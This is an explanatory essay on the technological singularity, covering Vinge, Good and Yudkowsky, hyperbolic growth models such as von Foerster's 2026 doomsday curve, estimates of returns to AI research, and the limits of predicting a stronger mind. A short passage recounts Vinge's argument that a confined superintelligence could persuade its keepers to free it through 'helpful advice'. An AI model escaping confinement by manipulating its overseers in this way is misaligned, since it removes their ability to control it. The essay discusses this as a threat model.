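# The limits of forecasting past a technological singularity, and the case for and against roadmaps for surviving it

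## What the singularity claim says and why it troubles planners

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than humans drive change far faster than before. By some definitions, it is also a period that nobody can predict beforehand. These machines are called superintelligences, meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Many writers expect them to arrive through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that capability grows ever faster.

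A survival roadmap is a plan, with later steps depending on earlier ones, meant to bring humanity safely through a singularity. Anyone who writes one needs some idea of where its steps lead, but according to the best-known version of the singularity claim, no one can have such an idea.

### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's wall

The earliest use of "singularity" that writers on the subject usually cite is in an obituary of John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computing, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who had known him for 25 years. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalls a conversation about accelerating technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam summarizes the conversation rather than quoting von Neumann directly,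 and he mentions neither a date nor intelligent machines. He also writes that most of von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War were right. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, but it did not come.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is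 docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, applied von Neumann's word to the machine Good had described. By his own later account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a short piece on it in the magazine *Omni*, which *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists as his first published piece on the subject. A dictionary of science fiction reprints the central passage in its entry *Singularity*. In it, Vinge compares the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and expects the world to pass far beyond human understanding. He also complains that a writer who sets a story more than a century ahead now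 needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

The same entry includes a 2001 interview in which Vinge explains how he differs from von Neumann. Both thought the future would become unknowable. As Vinge understood him, von Neumann thought the advance of technology alone would cause this, while Vinge thought the cause would be technology creating something smarter than a human.

Vinge (1993) made the full argument ten years after *Omni*, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that humanity would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he named four routes to it: computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, intimate links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence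 arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

That window rested largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and Vinge acknowledged that it was uncertain how much hardware would match a human mind. At an August 1992 workshop he describes, a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude of the human brain. Most accepted an estimate of ten to forty years until hardware caught up. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, which could leave the machines ten orders of magnitude short. In that case, Vinge wrote, there might never be a singularity, and hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. The two minorities' estimates differed by about seven orders of magnitude, which makes a 25-year window look narrow.

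Vinge expects a break with the past because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection works. Humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run through "what if" questions in their heads. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and other animals. Writers of technically careful science fiction were the first to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and it was moving closer. They could once place their wildest inventions millions of years away, but now even an empire spanning the planets of one solar system seemed to lie beyond the wall.

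Vinge said different things at different times about how much people can know of what follows a singularity. In a 1995 interview with *Wired*, preserved in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, replying to critics, he reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that its existence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He called this the mild form and thought it very credible. His intuition still favoured the strong form, though he admitted he had no decisive argument for it. The difference matters a great deal to planners, because they can still make some plans for a future that is only harder to understand.

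### Claims that travel under one name

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was among those critics. He complained that different authors meant different things by "the singularity", and sometimes the same author did on different occasions. An essay that is hostile to the whole vocabulary, Tyler's *The Singularity is Nonsense*, quotes his list in full:

- Verticality: a point in time at which technological development becomes extremely fast.
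- Superintelligence: the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence.
- Unpredictability: a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what follows directly from physics.

Suppose a battery company fills a hall with robots and narrow software that test thousands of compounds a day, and its batteries improve faster than ever before. This would be Verticality on a small scale. None of the machines would be smarter than a chemist, and the sales department could still forecast next year's battery from this year's improvement curve.

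Suppose the company had one machine that was more intelligent than any living chemist, but it was slow and extremely expensive to run, and every compound it proposed had to wait two years for safety tests. Superintelligence would have arrived, but the pace would hardly have changed. The managers could not predict which compound the machine would propose, though they might be fairly confident that it would be a good one.

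Finally, take away both the robots and the machine and let the company's fate hang on a war that nobody can call in advance. Its future is now unpredictable for reasons as old as politics. (This last case is weaker than Bostrom's Unpredictability, which rules out nearly all prediction, but it shows that neither speed nor superior minds are needed for forecasts to fail.)

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches. He thought extreme speed was a plausible side effect. In slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) explains that he borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics, where it means a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. He did not mean that anything would become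 infinite, although some growth equations do reach infinity at a finite date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, sorted the field differently, into three schools that each have a modest core claim and a bolder one. His essay appeared in 2007 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported his work.

The Accelerating Change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. It also makes the stronger claim that this acceleration follows smooth curves, typically exponential, which allow fairly precise dates for future inventions. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, according to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research.

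Yudkowsky calls Vinge's school of thought the Event Horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced every advance so far, so improving on those brains will make the future different in kind. The strong claim adds that a forecaster would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, so the future after such a mind arrives is absolutely unpredictable.

The Intelligence Explosion school traces back to I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. Its core claim is that improvements in intelligence feed back into further improvements. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, like a chain reaction in a nuclear pile, and that the process quickly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

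Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. For example, someone might extend today's trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make a prediction for 2099. The strong Event Horizon claim rules out any such prediction, while the strong Intelligence Explosion claim implies that the date is far too late, because progress will by then run at the speed of transistors. So a writer who uses Kurzweil's curves to date the singularity, and then follows Vinge in saying that nothing beyond it can be predicted, should explain why the curves hold until that point and then fail.

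Tyler doubts that there is a single point past which nothing can be predicted. He attributes the limits of prediction to chaos, in which small uncertainties about the starting point grow into large ones. Some things become unpredictable within seconds and others stay predictable for billions of years, so chaos sets no common date for prediction to fail. He also does not expect machines to pass the human level suddenly, because people differ widely in ability and machines already lead in some areas while trailing badly in others. These arguments count against a single point of failure, but they count less against the worry that the particular things a survival plan depends on, such as what a superintelligence would do with its power, are among the first to become unpredictable.

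### A survival guide for a future nobody can see

Vinge's 1993 essay is subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, and in the abstract he asks whether people can guide events so that they survive. The question is odd coming from an author who holds that existing models fail at the singularity, and Vinge clearly saw the difficulty.

Vinge first argues that the obvious ways to prevent or control the singularity would fail. If it can happen, he argues, it will, because every advance in automation gives such a large competitive advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first. He also doubts that confinement would work, because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would, over years of its own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Built-in rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted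 rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

Vinge argues that humans can still influence the singularity at its start, because they are its initiators and have the freedom to establish initial conditions, much as small things set off an avalanche. He concedes that "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". He proposes amplifying human intelligence alongside research on AI, but by the end of *The Coming Technological Singularity* he admits that he had hoped to find some clearly safer approaches this way and had not. He is sure only that people should consider his proposals and that these might give them more options.

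The same tension appears in Vinge's 2005 slides. He distinguishes a soft takeoff, a transition that lasts years, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious warning. He calls the hard version quite possibly beyond any rational planning. He also asks what people can do to make the bad versions less likely, and recommends trying for a soft one. This advice is coherent if someone knows which actions now favour a soft takeoff, but Vinge offers reasons for hope about this more than evidence.

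Vinge's window closes in 2030, and *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which ends around 2033. A person who drafts a survival roadmap in 2026 is therefore working within both forecast periods, though neither date shows that anything is about to happen.

### The argument against roadmaps

Put as strongly as possible, the case against planning runs as follows.

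1. Past some point, processes that people cannot model drive events.
2. A step in a plan is justified only if the planner can say how it changes the outcome.
3. What happens past that point decides whether humanity survives.
4. So no survival roadmap is justified.

If premises 1 and 3 are true, nobody can trace how a step would affect the outcome that matters. Premise 2 then implies that no step is justified, and neither is a roadmap, since it consists of steps. The argument doesn't support waiting either, because waiting is also a choice whose effect on survival nobody could trace.

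The argument assumes that people who cannot model a process also cannot say how an action affects its result, which is not always true. Nobody can model how the balls tumble in a lottery drum, yet anyone can say that a second ticket with a different number doubles the chance of winning the jackpot. Whether anything about superintelligence resembles the lottery is open to dispute, but the conclusion follows only if "cannot model" also rules out knowing how actions change the odds.

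Much of the dispute over premise 1 is about that strength. The *Wired* version of Vinge's claim is strong enough for the argument, but his milder 1998 version would need further support, because a future that is less understandable may still be possible to model. In a message that Hanson passed on to a mailing list (Hanson 1998, *Singularity*), Vinge also agreed that a person who became greater than human would see the singularity more as a horizon. A horizon recedes as the traveller advances, so a planner who can revise the plan along the way may be better placed than one who has to fix every step today.

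Premise 2 sets a standard of proof, and professional decision-makers would disagree about how strict it should be. Almost no plan in any field passes if the planner must know the result of each step, but many might if it is enough that each step probably improves the odds. Vinge defends his own proposals by saying they may give people more options, which would satisfy only a still weaker standard. But it can be hard to establish even whether a step helps or harms, including one as simple as hurrying to build the machine. Good held that human survival depends on building it early. Vinge read Good's paper and thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences, since such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

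As for premise 3, some of what decides survival happens before the singularity. Vinge worried that weapons of mass destruction could destroy humanity before any superintelligence arrived, and a plan to prevent that doesn't require predicting what follows the singularity. His avalanche comparison also suggests that initial conditions set by humans might determine how the singularity itself turns out. A defender of the argument can reply that a planner would still have to know which conditions lead to which outcome, and that this requires knowledge of what happens after the singularity. If so, the dispute over premise 3 becomes the dispute over premise 1, along with the question of how much a less capable mind can work out in advance about a more capable one.

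## Growth equations that reach infinity, and what their dates mean

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, often because its value grows without limit. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at x = 0. Some growth equations have a singularity like this at a calendar date. In one of them, the date is Friday 13 November 2026.

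### Two kinds of growth

Take a population of N people that grows by the same percentage every year. Its equation is

dN/dt = aN

where a is the growth rate (0.01 for 1% a year). The solution is N = N₀e^(at), with N₀ the starting population. This is exponential growth. At 1% a year the population doubles every 69 years, forever. The numbers become enormous, but on every date they are finite.

Now let the percentage itself rise as the population rises:

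dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k above 0

This is hyperbolic growth, and four steps solve it.

1. Collect everything that contains N on one side: N^−(1+k) dN = a dt.
2. Integrate from time 0, when the population is N₀, to time t: (N₀^−k − N^−k)/k = at.
3. Rearrange: N^−k = N₀^−k − akt.
4. Raise both sides to the power −1/k: N = (N₀^−k − akt)^(−1/k).

The bracket in the last line shrinks at a constant rate and reaches zero at time T = 1/(akN₀^k). Raising zero to a negative power means dividing by zero, so the population has no finite value at T.

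If k is 1 and a population of one million grows at first by 1% a year, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 100 years. Exponential growth from the same start would produce 2.7 million people in that time. The formula gives 100 million people in year 99 and minus 100 million in year 101.

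In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate at any moment equals 1 divided by the product of k and the years left until T, so today's growth rate can be used to calculate T. If k is 1 and growth is 2% a year, the equation reaches infinity in 50 years. This date is only as reliable as the assumption that the growth rate will keep rising with size.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied the second equation to humanity. The usual assumption was that crowding slows the growth of animal populations, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, because the animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that creatures able to communicate could instead form coalitions, until the whole species acted together against nature. A bigger coalition would be better at keeping its members alive, so each person's contribution to growth,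 births minus deaths, would rise with the number of people.

They expected this effect to be weak. To measure it, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarded any that seemed to be copied from the others, and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In the notation used above, k is 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so the effect was strong, with each doubling of the population roughly doubling the growth rate. The estimates deviated from the curve by about 7% on average, and the margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way. The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, which appears in the paper's title.

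Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that the curve would have let Charlemagne predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, each using the evidence of their day. The table compares the curve with what happened next. The actual figures for 1960, 1976, 1988 and 2011 come from *Human Population* (2018), a set of university lecture slides.

| Year | Fitted curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
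|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1976 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 1988 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | about 6.1 |
| 2011 | 11.6 | 7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |

The forecast did well for about three decades. In the 1970s and 1980s it was closer to the actual population than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Accounts differ on when it failed. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) says the population fell behind the forecast from about 1993, while the lecture slides show it following the curve until about 1999. The actual and forecast population curves cross in the mid-1990s, so the date of failure depends on how large a gap counts as failure.

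The assumption behind the curve had failed much earlier. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, cited by UA.News, puts the peak of the world's growth rate in the early 1960s, only a few years after the paper appeared. The curve predicted average growth of 2.2% a year between 1976 and 1988, 3.0% from then to 1999, and 4.6% from 1999 to 2011. The dates in the slides imply actual rates of about 1.9%, 1.7% and 1.3%. The population stayed ahead of the curve for so long because it had started above it. In 1987 the journal *Science* printed an article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which Umpleby lists among his publications in *Papers on World Population*. The title was accurate, but the population total alone didn't show that growth had stopped accelerating a generation before.

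Von Foerster and colleagues missed a change in how people behave when fewer children die. The Bulgarian news site Vesti.bg (2026), in *Проучване от 1960 г*, summarizes the view of many present-day experts that medicine, sanitation and better food supplies drove the population boom by keeping children alive, and that families then chose to have fewer of them, helped by contraception and the move to cities. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that doomsday would not arrive if families shrank to a little over two children, which meant cutting the birth rate by about half, but they thought this would take an extraordinarily difficult control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat". The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

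Even with large families, the population could not have followed the curve until its date. On the curve, the population always doubles in about half the remaining time. By the spring of 2025, some 120 billion people would have had to double their number in nine months, the length of one pregnancy. The curve also fails for the distant past, where it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. Von Foerster and colleagues pointed this out themselves and explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning so far back.

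The date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. The 5.5-year margin made the date look firmer than it was, because it assumes the equation is right and covers only the uncertainty in fitting it. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, reports that a doomsday around 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, also fits reasonably well.

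### Roodman's version with chance built in

David Roodman, an economist then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied the idea to world economic output instead of population in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The reason to expect hyperbolic growth is similar. More output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output further.

The 1960 fit treats history as a smooth curve with separate errors scattered around it. If a plague puts one century's figure below the curve, the next century's can be back on it. Roodman made chance part of the growth process. At every moment, output changes by an amount that depends on its current level, plus a random shock. The next change starts from the resulting level, so a plague has lasting effects. One fitted equation also produces many possible futures, which gives a distribution of dates for reaching infinity instead of a single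 date. With data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, the median date was 2047.

Roodman took the projection of infinite output in 2047 as evidence that the world economy is unstable over the long run. He did not believe output would become infinite in that or any other year. If the economy is unstable, steady growth of a few percent a year, which looks normal to anyone born since 1950, may be a poor guide to the coming century. When he included natural resources that production uses up, explosive growth could turn into a collapse.

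Growth in recent decades was also slower than his fitted model predicts. Population is again the reason. Growth accelerated earlier because extra output supported more people, who raised output further, but rich societies have largely stopped turning extra output into extra people. Machines that do research might restore this feedback, since money could then buy researchers directly. If so, the long record of world output is little help in estimating the date, which would depend on how much research the machines did and how much each further advance required.

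### Returns to research

Models of an intelligence explosion usually start with software, meaning the algorithms, code and training methods that let a given stock of chips do more. Their central quantity is the returns parameter r, the number of times software capability doubles when the total research input doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on AI software would make that software four times as capable.

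Suppose AI systems do all of this research and the number of chips is fixed. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But each doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If r is 2, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research, done at twice the speed, so it takes 0.71 times as long. If r is 0.5, it needs four times as much research and takes twice as long.

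Let S be software capability. By the definition of r, S rises as the r-th power of all the research done so far, and research accumulates at a speed proportional to S, so dS/dt is proportional to S^(2−1/r). This has the same form as the population equation, with k = 1 − 1/r. When r is above 1, k is positive, so growth is hyperbolic and S reaches infinity in finite time. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is below 1, growth continues but its percentage rate falls.

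The next table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months and that r never changes.

| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Time to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 16 years | never |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | never |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | about 9 years |
| 1.9 | 8.6 months | 3.2 months | about 3.6 years |

In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research organization Forethought used values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. That range covers outcomes from a quick fade to an acceleration faster than any in the table. They still estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

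More than twenty researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a newer assessment on 28 September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). It relies on a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else got in the way. They stress that the uncertainty is substantial.

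Those figures describe a world in which machines already do all the research. Two weeks earlier, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, had asked whether the loop is strong enough today, while humans still do much of the work. In their model progress sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or chips, if the product of three numbers is above 1:

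- The return to research, which is the same quantity as r. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set this at 1.
- The response of AI capabilities to better software. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and put this number at 6.5.
- The response of research effort to more capable AI. There is almost no direct evidence about this one.

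The first two numbers multiply to 6.5, so the third must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would therefore have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. One point is roughly the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to nothing, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. They think the engineers' answer is very likely too high, so the true figure is probably lower still. They conclude that AI progress is not currently sustaining its own acceleration, but they expect the figure to rise.

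This conclusion is less certain than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency improves, from 2.5-fold a year for pretraining at the largest scales to tenfold a year for the whole development process. If the lower figure replaces their tripling and everything else stays the same, the threshold rises to about 18%. With the higher figure, it falls to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. A consistent calculation would also have to revise the growth of research effort, which may recently have sped up, and faster growth pushes the threshold back up. The best published calibration therefore can't yet establish whether AI research is above or below the threshold, though it does show which measurements would settle the question.

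The 2025 and 2026 papers are not independent of each other either. Davidson co-wrote the September 28 paper, which cites Cunningham and colleagues for its statement that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold.

### Thorstad's doubts and the bottlenecks

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for an intelligence explosion is far weaker than its supporters assume. He says that a claim as strong as growth accelerating until machines leave humans far behind needs strong evidence, and that most of its defenders have offered only sketches. He also lists reasons to expect the growth to slow.

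Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues documented this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Improving computer chips at the same pace, for example, had come to require about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

The 18-fold increase in research effort does not by itself rule out an explosion. It amounts to a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about 21 times in the same four decades, so r was about 5. Ideas had become much harder to find, but the returns were still far above the threshold. No explosion followed because chips did not do the research on chips, and the extra researchers had to come from the rest of the economy. Thorstad is right that diminishing returns are nearly universal, but an explosion depends on how steeply returns diminish, which r already measures.

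His point about bottlenecks is harder to answer. A process that needs several things can go only as fast as the slowest one allows. In a simple example from Cunningham and colleagues, training a model has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is very good at improving one but can't improve the other. Even if the first part comes to need no computing power at all, the total only halves. Progress might look explosive for a while before it reaches that limit. They call this a growth spurt, and they expect spurts to be common because AI will almost certainly be better at some parts of the work than at others.

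Computing power for experiments is the most discussed candidate for a bottleneck. Researchers have to test an idea to know whether it works, and a million AI researchers with the same chips as before would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. But they reply that nobody knows whether experiments need this. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small models to larger ones, and better methods might let them learn more from small tests.

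A related worry is that better algorithms may help only at ever larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that past algorithmic progress has mostly benefited the largest models. In an extreme version of such a world, progress would stop soon after the supply of chips stopped growing, however good the algorithms became. They also suggest that companies had little reason to look for algorithms that work without more chips, because they were buying more every year. This reading is more favorable to an explosion.

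Training time is another limit, since the largest runs can take three months or more. In the table above, with r at 1.9, the fifth doubling takes 3.2 months and the sixth would take about 2.3, which is less than one such run. This limit resembles the nine months of pregnancy in von Foerster's case, although it may be less rigid. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers could improve one model repeatedly after its main training, and that more efficient training would shorten the runs. They do not know how far either method can go.

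AI progress may be uneven because useful data is easier to get in some fields than in others. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and quickly test which ones succeed, while in biology it may have to wait for a cell culture. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. They think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate in the near term. Planners might then face very different timetables for cyberattacks and new medicines.

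There are also two general replies to the bottleneck objection. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research overcomes the tasks that remain hard to automate. More capable AI can also earn more money to buy more chips and data, though construction limits how fast this loop can run. These replies show only that bottlenecks might not stop an explosion, and Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on most bottlenecks as mixed, indirect or missing.

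Thorstad's remaining objections concern physical limits and the meaning of "more intelligent". He notes that in many fields, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance. How much this matters depends on how growth is measured. In the example with one million people, the population doubles fewer than seven times in the first 99 years and would have to double infinitely many times in the last one. If real-world effects depend more on the number of doublings than on the raw quantity, change is fairly slow along most of a hyperbolic curve, and the extreme change falls in a stretch that physical limits would cut off anyway.

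An acceleration could still overwhelm a planner without any quantity coming near infinity. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and call the weaker case "self-sustaining acceleration". If r stayed at 1.9 for only five doublings, software would become 32 times as capable in under three years rather than five, and the acceleration could then stop for good.

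### Reading a date of infinity

Every equation in this family stops holding before its date, because some real process takes a minimum amount of time or uses up a finite resource. The date is therefore an outer limit on how long the equation can hold. It doesn't establish whether anything remarkable will happen then. In the population case, the growth rate had begun to fall more than sixty years before the date.

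A forecaster can learn much more from the mechanism behind growth than from the curve alone. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes how Enrico Fermi's team built the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in 1942. Fermi had calculated that the pile of uranium and graphite would sustain a chain reaction somewhere between its 56th and 57th layers. In the experiment, each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. If the same factor had applied only to the neutrons that atoms release instantly, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who extended the graph of past readings, or kept adding bricks to see what happened, would have had no warning that growth could be so much faster.

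Yudkowsky doubts that anyone understands intelligence well enough for predictions as exact as Fermi's. He hopes to answer the coarser question of whether the returns on improving AI are well below one, slightly above it or far above it. The corresponding quantities for a planner in 2026 are r, the productivity gain from each new model, and the share of research that still has to wait for people or chips. AI companies could measure most of these. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish such figures, while Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider making companies report them to governments and outside auditors. Unlike a countdown to 2047, a plan that says what to do if the measured gain passes 15% per index point gives planners something to act on, even if the threshold later needs correcting.

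The equations don't describe what happens after the date they reach infinity. For 2027, von Foerster's formula requires raising a negative number to the power 0.99, which has no real value. Demographers can still estimate population beyond the formula's date of 13 November 2026. The United Nations projection reported by Vesti.bg has world population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084, almost six decades after the supposed singularity. That projection may prove wrong.

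A curve that reaches infinity therefore does not support the first premise of the argument against roadmaps, that processes people cannot model will drive events past some point. If the premise is true, it must be because of the machines and what they would choose to do.

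## Predicting the choices and discoveries of a more capable mind

An argument now named after Vinge holds that people cannot exactly predict the choices of a machine smarter than any person. An older argument, by the philosopher of science Karl Popper, applies to the discoveries such a machine would make. In both arguments, people could completely predict a choice or discovery only if they had already arrived at it themselves.

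### Two arguments with one structure

Vinge encountered this problem when writing fiction. After writing a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence, he tried to write a similar one about a human. The editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that neither he nor anyone else could write such a story. An author has to invent a character's ideas, so the character can't have better ideas than the author can come up with.

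*Vinge's Principle*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI alignment site Arbital, applies the same reasoning to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

1. Suppose a weaker player could predict the move that a stronger player would make in any position.
2. The weaker player could then make that move whenever the position came up.
3. The weaker player would therefore play at least as well as the stronger one, which contradicts the starting assumption.
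4. So the weaker player cannot predict every move.

The words "in any position" matter because a spectator with a leaked list of the moves in one game could predict all of them and still play badly the next day.

Popper set out his argument in the preface he wrote in 1957 for *The Poverty of Historicism*. By historicism he meant the belief that social science should predict history by finding the laws or trends beneath it, as Marx did when he forecast the end of capitalism. Popper (1972), in *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish translation of the book, gives five steps:

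1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. So there can be no theory of historical development that works like theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has an impossible aim, and it collapses.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper as saying that if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Popper found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. Elsewhere he gave a more complicated proof that a person or machine trying to predict its own future results would get the answer only after the event. He thought the same was true of whole societies of predictors.

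Unlike Vinge's principle, which compares a weaker mind with a stronger one, Popper's argument compares people with their own later selves, so it doesn't depend on superintelligence. If it is sound, it applied in 1957 as much as it will after any singularity, so it can't by itself explain why prediction should fail at one particular point in the future. His proof also covers only self-prediction, so it doesn't rule out prediction by a more capable outsider. A mathematics teacher can often predict what a pupil will work out next week, and a superintelligence might predict human discoveries in the same way even if it could not predict its own.

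Arbital restricts Vinge's principle to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to predictions that people make without machine aid. A commenter on the entry objects that a person could predict every move Deep Blue makes by working through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in theory, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second. A person who examined one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work, and over a thousand years to reproduce a move that took it three minutes.

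Running a second copy of the program would be much quicker. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, the copy shows which move the original will make. But using this method to check whether a superintelligence is safe would mean running a copy of it before knowing the answer. The copy would also have to face exactly the same situation as the original, which is hard to arrange outside chess.

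### Why the winner is easier to predict than the moves

Chess players have numerical ratings, and the Elo formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, the expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For a gap of 800 points, 10^(−2) is 0.01, so E is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The stronger player should collect about 99 points from 100 games.

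| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

The champion's moves are much harder to predict than the result. White has 20 legal first moves, and a spectator who knows nothing about chess can only give each a 5% chance. A decent player will do much better, since many later moves are close to forced. But even if this player guesses the champion's move correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting every move right over a game of 40 moves is 0.9^40, or about 1.5%, if the guesses are independent. The same player can correctly predict the winner before the game starts about 99 times in 100.

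Vingean uncertainty means being unsure what a more capable agent will do while being fairly sure it will reach its goal. For example, as a chess program gets stronger, it gets harder to guess its moves but easier to predict that it will win.

The champion's unpredictability is different from ordinary randomness. Suppose a spectator gives odds for each of the champion's possible moves, and a second machine picks its moves by lottery, using exactly those odds. The spectator's forecast for the next move is then the same for both machines, but the forecast for the game is different because the lottery machine will soon blunder. The spectator should suspect that a bizarre move by the champion is better than it looks, but should expect the lottery machine to lose sooner after making one.

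It seems odd that anyone can be confident about a game but not about its moves. The rules of chess determine where every sequence of moves leads, but no mind can work through all the sequences, as *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains on If Anyone Builds It, the site accompanying a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. An observer surprised by a stronger player's move therefore learns something about chess itself, namely that some line of play is better than they had thought.

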